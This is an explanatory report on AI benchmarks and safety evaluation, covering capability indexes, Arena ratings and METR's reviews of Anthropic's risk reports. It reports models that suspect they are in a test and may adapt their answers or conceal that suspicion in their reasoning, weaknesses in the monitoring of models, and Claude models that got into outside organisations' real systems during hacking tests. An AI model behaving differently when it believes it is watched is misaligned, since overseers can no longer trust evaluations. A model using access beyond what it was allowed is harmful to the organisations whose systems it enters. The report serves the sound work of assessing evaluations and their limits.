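They collected many models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models:

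capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is a model's standardised result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Finally, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this capability score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

Many of the correlations with capability were high, including those for tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics. They were much weaker for tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models looked less safe on tests of knowledge useful for building weapons. The paper's title refers to the risk that a company will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

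A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may actually be more truthful, and the most capable models often come from companies that can also afford the most safety training. But if a benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as a mathematics test, it adds little information, and a company could improve its score without doing any safety work.

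The later AILuminate and HELM Safety results show a looser connection between capability and safety scores. In AILuminate, Anthropic's large and small models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku) got the same grade as each other, as did those from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), Meta (Llama 3.1 405B and 8B) and Mistral. Google's small Gemma 2 9B did better than its much more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developer seems to matter more than model size, though AILuminate's five broad grades can hide smaller differences.

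Safety scores do not always rise with capability. On HELM Safety, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.85 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for GPT-5, but Grok 4, which is far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.84. Stanford HAI also describes a 2024 comparison of 11 models in which GPT-4 was the most accurate, but the much smaller Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic content, scoring 0.98. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Llama 2 7B, scored only 0.39 on that measure.

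A model can also look safe because it lacks capability. In an MLCommons pilot study, researchers gave models images and questions that were dangerous only in combination, such as a picture of a bottle of bleach with the question "Should I drink this?" Some open models seemed safe because they had misunderstood the question. Their safety scores could get worse as they became more capable, even if their developers changed nothing about safety. Ghosh and colleagues want future tests to distinguish systems that are safe by design from those that are safe by accident.

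### Models that suspect a test

Every benchmark relies on the assumption that a model behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety* lists a report that OpenAI's newer models also increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

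Let p be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of unsafe behaviour in those cases, and b its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases, and its measured misbehavior rate across all cases is 0.5%. If suspicion makes no difference, the model also misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, its rate when it thinks the situation is real is 0.005/0.04, or 12.5%, which is 25 times as high. The measured rate alone cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

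The obvious remedy, looking only at the test runs without suspicion, would leave just 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model behaved safely in all 40, its true rate of unsafe behavior could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, for example because their scenarios offered less temptation.

Testers usually learn that a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning. The Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

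A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less for some benchmarks than for others. A chatbot that refuses a blunt request for a nerve gas recipe has little reason to answer differently when the request is real. An agent that could cheat on a task has more reason to act differently, because it could gain by cheating when it expects no one to check. Suspicion would also distort a score less if the model were equally suspicious in ordinary use, so testers need to measure how often it suspects a test there too. More realistic prompts would help, but MLCommons deliberately uses artificial ones in AILuminate because it thinks using real conversations of this kind would almost inevitably violate people's privacy.

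## Composite capability indexes and leaderboards

Safety scores are hard to interpret without some measure of how capable each model is. The Future of Life Institute also uses a capability ranking, the public leaderboard Arena, when choosing which companies to grade. Arena asks members of the public which of two answers they prefer. Two other prominent rankings combine many tests into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, while the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty.

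### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, launched version 5 of its Index in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, a small November update that kept the weights at 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Index points per task |
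|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with thousands of files | 91 | 15% | Scored by comparison |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% | 0.01 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer work through a command line | 66 | 10% | 0.15 |
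| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 70 | 15% | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research problems in physics | 40 | 10% | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005 |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column shows each test's weight divided by its number of tasks. One physics problem in CritPt counts as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond, so a few very hard problems can separate the scores of two models that otherwise do equally well.

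A score also depends on how the benchmark treats partial success. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any essential check, and GDP.pdf gives credit only for an answer that meets every criterion. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for each objective the model completes, unless the model breaks a rule. When Artificial Analysis introduced this test in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%. It completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows, which would also be a reasonable score to report.

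AA-Briefcase works differently from the others. Part of its score comes from model judges, which compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, a number calculated from wins and losses (the system comes from chess), and converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A test's influence on a ranking depends on its scale as well as its weight. For one test with a 15% weight in its Index, Artificial Analysis converts Elo scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and cuts off anything outside that range. A lead of 100 Elo points becomes 0.05 on this scale, or 0.75 points in the Index after weighting. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points, with the official weight unchanged.

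The judges for these comparisons are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which the Index ranks. As with AILuminate, using several judges limits bias towards any one judge's developer. This makes comparisons among those three companies fairer, but it wouldn't remove any preference the judges share for those companies' style over, say, a Chinese company's.

Artificial Analysis has estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the Index, based on repeating the tests more than ten times with certain models. Repeating the tests measures how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the result depends on which 40 physics problems or 70 science tasks are in the set. The standard error from the choice of tasks is at most 0.5/√n for a test with n tasks. For Terminal-Bench-Science, that is 6 percentage points, or 0.9 points in the Index. Combining the errors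 for all the tests except AA-Briefcase gives a 95% margin of up to about ±3 points. The uncertainty in the gap between two models is probably smaller, because both attempt the same tasks, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is more capable.

The setting that lets users choose how much effort a model puts into a task can make a much bigger difference. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, but its score varied by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort. The average cost of a task rose from $0.98 at the lowest effort to $10.04 at the highest. At its lowest effort, the model therefore scored about 35, roughly the same as the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

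### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average needs every model to take every test, and it stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids both problems with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

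C is the model's capability, which becomes its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can still behave quite differently:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
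|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Nobody has to set weights by hand, but the method does give benchmarks unequal influence. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, the information that a benchmark provides about a model is roughly proportional to

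α²p(1 − p) / σ²

where p is the model's expected score and σ measures how noisy the benchmark is. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would tell us about seven times as much about a model near ECI 145. A benchmark on which a model should score 95% tells us only about a fifth as much as one on which it should score 50%. The weights therefore differ from model to model, and an old, easy benchmark fades out by itself as models improve.

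Old benchmarks remain useful for linking models from different periods. Epoch can compare a 2023 model tested only on easy benchmarks with a 2026 model tested only on hard ones if enough models in between were tested on both kinds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind the ECI, proposes using the resulting scale to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

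Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Its software generates thousands of combinations of values that are plausible given the published scores. A model's ECI is its average capability over these combinations, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is.

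The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Uncertainty about the gap between the two has a larger effect on models that score far from them. For example, a model at 170 is 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but would score about 172 if the two fixed models were really 5% closer together.

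Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. It says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the formula being right. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. The 20 points between the two fixed models would then be four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in task length.

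The intervals also depend on the formula being right. They don't cover the possibility that "general capability" is the wrong thing to estimate, or that Epoch's selection of benchmarks favours certain skills. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, which still leaves it a lot of choice. A single number can also hide differences between domains, which Epoch's separate domain indexes show. A model with a general ECI of 155 may do as well on mathematics as a typical model at ECI 160. Epoch warns that highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

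### Who runs the tests

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, but some of the total scores on its site are estimates for models it has not yet tested. Raschka (2026) copies the scores into an online gallery of language models and records these estimates until the independent results arrive. Anyone who downloads the scores without checking which are labelled as estimates may mistake an estimate for a measurement.

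Raschka also explains why outsiders can't always reproduce a total exactly. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the Index, but the rating on the model's page can change afterwards. The difference is usually small. Mistral Large 4's four category scores (40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7) average 26.05, and its official total was 26.0.

Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, takes other scores from the benchmarks' own leaderboards, and copies some from developers' reports. A model's score can differ considerably between sources. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch's own tests averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 percentage points. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings, though developers often don't publish enough detail to confirm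 this. On a benchmark with a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the difference between 55% and 65% corresponds to 2 to 5 ECI points. The model's other scores would reduce the effect, but the reduction would be small for a model with only four scores.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 416 tests from the technical reports of 117 models, and kept 158 after removing tests with results for fewer than three models and making other checks. Results for even well-known tests were often missing. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in the reports for 61 of the 117 models, and Humanity's Last Exam in 56. A developer may omit a test because it came out too late or doesn't suit the model, but also because the result was bad.

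Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that selective reporting could bias the ECI. Epoch therefore adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it for models whose scores come mostly from their developers.

Developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and independent testing doesn't prevent this. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

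### BenchScope and the effect of weights

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined how much a composite's ranking depends on its design, using the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. This leaderboard ranked 4,576 open models by their average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

They first asked how many different things the six scores measured. If one pattern accounts for a share λ₁ of the variation between models, a second independent pattern for λ₂, and so on, then

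effective number of dimensions = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

One leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks scored 1.7 on a measure of how many separate patterns its results contained. The measure is 6 if six patterns matter equally and 1 if a single pattern explains everything. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six effectively counted the same ability twice.

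Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 sets of random weights. In 38% of trials, a different model came first than under equal weights, and 23 models came first at least once. The 38% applies when every combination of weights is equally likely, so a single benchmark would have more than half the total weight in about one trial in five. Sha and Zhao repeated the exercise with weights closer to equal and further from it. The middle column below is calculated from the distributions they used.

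| Random weights | Usual range of one benchmark's weight | Trials with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 8–27% | 12% |
| Moderately unequal | 6–32% | 19% |
| Every combination equally likely | 1–52% | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two benchmarks | 0–98% | 63% |

The 12% and 19% figures better indicate what would happen if two sensible people each chose the weights. A new leader in one case out of eight is still a lot, because first place gets most of the attention. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics.

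Changing the set of benchmarks also had a large effect. Without MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, but nine of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. With only three benchmarks, chosen because they overlapped little, five of the original top ten remained.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their evidence is less direct than this suggests, because they measured the effect of weights mainly by how often the leader changed and the effect of selection mainly by how much the whole order changed. Leaving out a benchmark is also the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the two choices are not really separate. In practice, though, whether a test counts for 15% or 20% probably matters less than which tests are included.

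These percentages don't carry over directly to current indexes. The Open LLM Leaderboard covered thousands of models, many of them slightly modified versions of one another. A small change in the tests' weights can easily reorder the closely scored models at the top. Artificial Analysis and Epoch cover fewer models, with clearer gaps between some of them. The version 5 tests also seem to reward more varied strengths. IT之家 reports that Opus 5.5 led on three of them and GPT-6 Astra on two, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0. When different models lead on different tests, the weights decide which comes first overall.

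In the September 2026 results of the Artificial Analysis Index, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. GPT-6 Astra was 7.1 percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and also did better on AutomationBench-AA, while Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and a science coding test. Shifting some weight from the last two tests to the first two would have put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead, and the reverse would have favoured Claude Fable 5.1. No weighting would have brought a model with 26 points near either of them.

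Sha and Zhao's method could show whether the leader in version 5 depends on the choice of weights. Artificial Analysis would only need to publish how often the leader changes when the weights of the four categories vary between, for example, 18% and 34%, the range it has used in the past year.

### What new versions do to comparisons over time

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its Index in 2026. By October it had replaced or revised every test in the January version. It had good reasons, since many tests had become too easy and some had public questions that developers could train on. But each new version changes what a given score means.

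| Change of version | Effect |
|---|---|
| To 4.0 (January 2026) | Highest score fell from 73 to 50 |
| From 4.1.1 to 4.3 (August to September) | Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 to 51 |
| From 4.2 to 4.3 (September) | Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra became a tie |
| From 4.3 to 5.0 (October) | Best open model's distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12 |

The first of these comes from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and the last from IT之家. Someone who plotted the scores without noting the versions would wrongly conclude that AI became much worse in January and that Claude Opus 5 got worse over the summer.

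The models that grade the answers also affect the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer grading models and updated one test. Scores rose slightly, which it attributed to more robust grading, and the rankings stayed mostly the same.

The growing gap between open and closed models is harder to explain. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with secret questions or answers from 20% of the total in version 4.1 to 40%, then 45%, then 60% in version 5. IT之家 argues that this removed the inflation developers had gained by optimising for public tests, which fits Epoch's warning about open-weight models. But version 5 also introduced harder tasks of a different kind, and the open models may be worse at those. HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. Artificial Analysis could measure the effect of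 secrecy by comparing each model's scores on public and secret questions of the same type and difficulty.

The timing of changes to a rating can also affect trust in it. Version 4.2 of the Index came out on 4 September 2026, soon after several major new models. Some critics online suspected that Artificial Analysis had rushed it out because GPT-6 Astra had scored no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though users found it far better. But Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had planned the changes for months, had held back updates to keep the Index stable during the launches, and then acted because the field was moving so fast. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points under version 4.2 and by 6 points under version 4.3.

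Both accounts fit the dates. If experienced users disagree with a test, it may well be flawed, and the rater should fix it. But a rater who revises tests after seeing unwelcome results can end up with an index that merely confirms what people already believed. Artificial Analysis could avoid this suspicion by announcing new tests before it runs new models on them and publishing scores under both the old and new versions of the index for a few months.

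Artificial Analysis has taken a step towards making models released years apart comparable. Alongside version 5 of its existing index, it launched a separate Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses item response theory to place these models on one scale. IT之家 reports that the new index covers major models since November 2022 and borrows from Epoch's method.

A statistical scale isn't completely fixed either. Epoch recalculates all scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's ECI may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Epoch also says it may change the two models that fix the scale. These shifts should be much smaller than a fall from 63 to 51, but anyone who quotes an ECI should still give the date.

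### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The ratings come from a formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

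Arena's software calculates the ratings that make all the votes together most likely. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead only 53%. As with the ECI, only differences between ratings matter, and two models can be rated against each other even if they have never been compared directly, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents.

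More votes make a rating more precise. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate after N votes is 50/√N percentage points, so

standard error of the rating ≈ 347 / √N

A model's rating has a standard error of 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and 3.5 points after 10,000.

Arena has an advantage over fixed tests because users keep bringing new prompts that developers can't memorise in advance. Its weakness is that votes measure preference. Voters can be wrong about which answer is correct, and may prefer one that is longer, friendlier or better formatted. Arena developed a correction for length and formatting, and later made the corrected ranking its default.

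Model rankings based on votes can differ considerably from those based on tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* says that a set of specialised indexes from Artificial Analysis matched Arena's standings in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first in both. But OpenAI was only tenth in Arena's text ranking, even though its GPT-5.5 came second in two of the eight Artificial Analysis indexes and in Arena's ranking for agents.

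### Private testing and the best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains an advantage, even if all the variants are equally good.

Suppose that each variant has the same true rating and gets 1,000 votes. Its measured rating will then differ from the true one by a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average error is zero for one variant, but the highest of several measured ratings will usually belong to a variant that was lucky. For two variants, the expected value of the higher rating is 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, and the figure grows with the number of variants:

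| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analysed about two million Arena comparisons and found that a few large companies had tested many private variants of their models. Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies got ratings 17 points apart.

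They also argued that large companies received far more data from Arena and could use it to train models that suit Arena's voters. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. This gave the team an interest in the outcome, but also the access it needed to submit its own models.

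Llama 4 had already caused a dispute before the study came out. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Maverick model had an Arena rating of 1,417, the second highest. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not to the model that people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to tighten its rules. When Arena tested the downloadable model, it came 32nd. The drop was too large to be due to chance, so users did prefer the experimental version.

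Arena rejected the accusation of unfairness. It said all developers could submit models, that some chose to submit more, and that private tests help developers find the version people like best. It saw no sense in publishing scores for models nobody could use. It also disputed some of the study's figures, but agreed to reconsider how it chose which models to show users.

The defence is partly right, because if the variants really differ, picking the best one gives users a better model. Suppose the true ratings and the random errors each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of 27 variants would then have a measured rating about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that would be real improvement and half would be luck, so the published score would still be about 16 points too high.

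New votes after the release can correct this excess, because a variant's luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones. If the developer tested many variants at once, Arena's later rules treat the score as provisional until enough new votes have arrived. In the example with 27 equally good variants, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would reduce the expected excess from 22 points to about 7, and counting only the new votes would remove it.

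Arena became a venture-funded company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers. Its ratings still come from the public's votes, but Arena decides which models to show, how often to show them and what developers may test in private, and some of those developers are now its customers.

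## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report and the dispute over who may evaluate

Anthropic also rates the risks of its own models. In February and August 2026, it published risk reports that rate several ways its models could cause a catastrophe, using levels such as "very low" and "low". METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. Unlike the company scorecards, METR's reviews can draw on evidence from inside the company.

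Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's report in October.

### What METR saw and who controlled the text

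Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". The internal version included the passages that Anthropic removed before publication, but it was still Anthropic's own account of its tests and safeguards.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, and says none of them altered its conclusions.

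A company's veto over publication matters even when it isn't used, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allows. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, readers might never have heard of it. METR's statement about redactions covers only this review, so it isn't evidence of how the veto might affect others.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's conclusion

Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight claims:

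| Subject | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Capability | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Known misalignment | The expected harm is low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in particular contexts | The expected harm is low |
| Safeguards against known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
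| Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | The risk is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to do harm without being noticed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in general, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some situations. The report also includes Claude's own review of the argument.

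METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on something like the first claim in the table. Anthropic itself lists two weaknesses of that claim: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A verdict based on limited capability also goes out of date faster than one based on good safeguards, and METR published its review three months after the period it covers.

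### Accepting a rating and rejecting the argument for it

A catastrophe from misalignment requires several things to go wrong together. In a simplified form,

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that the model is capable enough × chance that safeguards fail

where each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Two people can agree on the product and disagree about every factor. The numbers below are invented:

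| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 50% | 80% |
| Risk now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the chance of sufficient capability rises to 50% | 1.25% | 10% |

The reviewer and the developer would both call today's risk low. But the reviewer thinks the developer's alignment work and safeguards provide much less protection than the developer believes, and would expect the risk to rise far more with a stronger model. A single published risk level hides this disagreement, which may matter more for the next model than the level itself.

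A reviewer may also accept a conclusion because of evidence the report left out. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

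METR wrote that, with only the report as evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. But by then it had other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do such work, including its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate.

Anyone who quotes only "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out the more useful half of both reviews. METR's agreement is also weaker evidence if its methods would often miss a higher risk. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that the risk is low, and that METR would agree in 90% of cases where it is low and in 60% of cases where it is higher. After METR agrees, the reader's confidence should be

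(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

or 86%. If METR wrongly agreed in only 10% of the high-risk cases, the result would be 97%. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real error rates, since no such catastrophe has occurred to test the reviews against.

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in each review, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The models may have been safe enough each time, but METR would also have agreed about as often if it were slow to recognise danger. Its detailed criticisms are therefore a better guide to its rigour than how often it agrees.

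### The examples missing from the public version

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public report. After reading them, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a rare direct comparison between public and private evidence about the same company. Raters such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI depend on what companies disclose, so they could not have taken into account examples they didn't know about, and agreement between them would not have revealed the problem.

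Anthropic has legitimate reasons to withhold some safety information. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An example of what a monitor missed, for instance, could well help someone get past it. But such examples are also some of the best evidence of how well the monitor works, so a company that redacts them for good reasons can still make its safeguards look better than they are.

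Giving an evaluator access can also reveal problems before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff then discovered, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, that the search had missed a set of test runs containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A rater who scored the July disclosure could not have known that it was incomplete.

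### More access and more redactions

The most important evidence in METR's October review is confidential, so nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the review, and readers have to trust METR's account of what it saw. SaferAI's ratings are easier to check, because an outsider can redo the sums and look up the sentence behind each score.

METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

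| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
| Evidence | Internal risk report only | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's disclosure | Reported that Anthropic made no redactions | Could report redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
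| Judgement of the risk | Low, as a best guess | Low, with the warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR had extra access, but readers can't see everything it found. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". Readers can still see METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow this down, which Mowshowitz regretted, so readers can't check an important part of the reasoning about what happens next.

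The lightweight October review had no redactions, while the deeper one did. Some redaction is probably unavoidable in deeper reviews, since an evaluator who sees more secrets will base more of its conclusions on them. METR is allowed to say where a redaction matters, so readers can at least know how much they are taking on trust.

METR also publishes evidence of how its reviews change the company's reports. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, published both reviews and explained how they differed. It did the same in May, and advised readers to use the review of the original version. Because both reviews are public, a company can't hide the less favorable one by correcting its report after criticism.

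A second evaluator with the same access would be the closest substitute for reproducibility. If Anthropic gave the internal report to two organisations that did not consult each other, they could publish how many of its eight claims they agreed on, even if the evidence stayed secret. Agreement would be more persuasive if the two organisations had different views about AI risk.

### METR's dependence on the companies

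Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what the company's own risk assessors have. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

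Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic decides whether SecureBio can publish, which is roughly the condition METR worked under in October. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

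Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who expects to negotiate with them again has a reason not to offend them.

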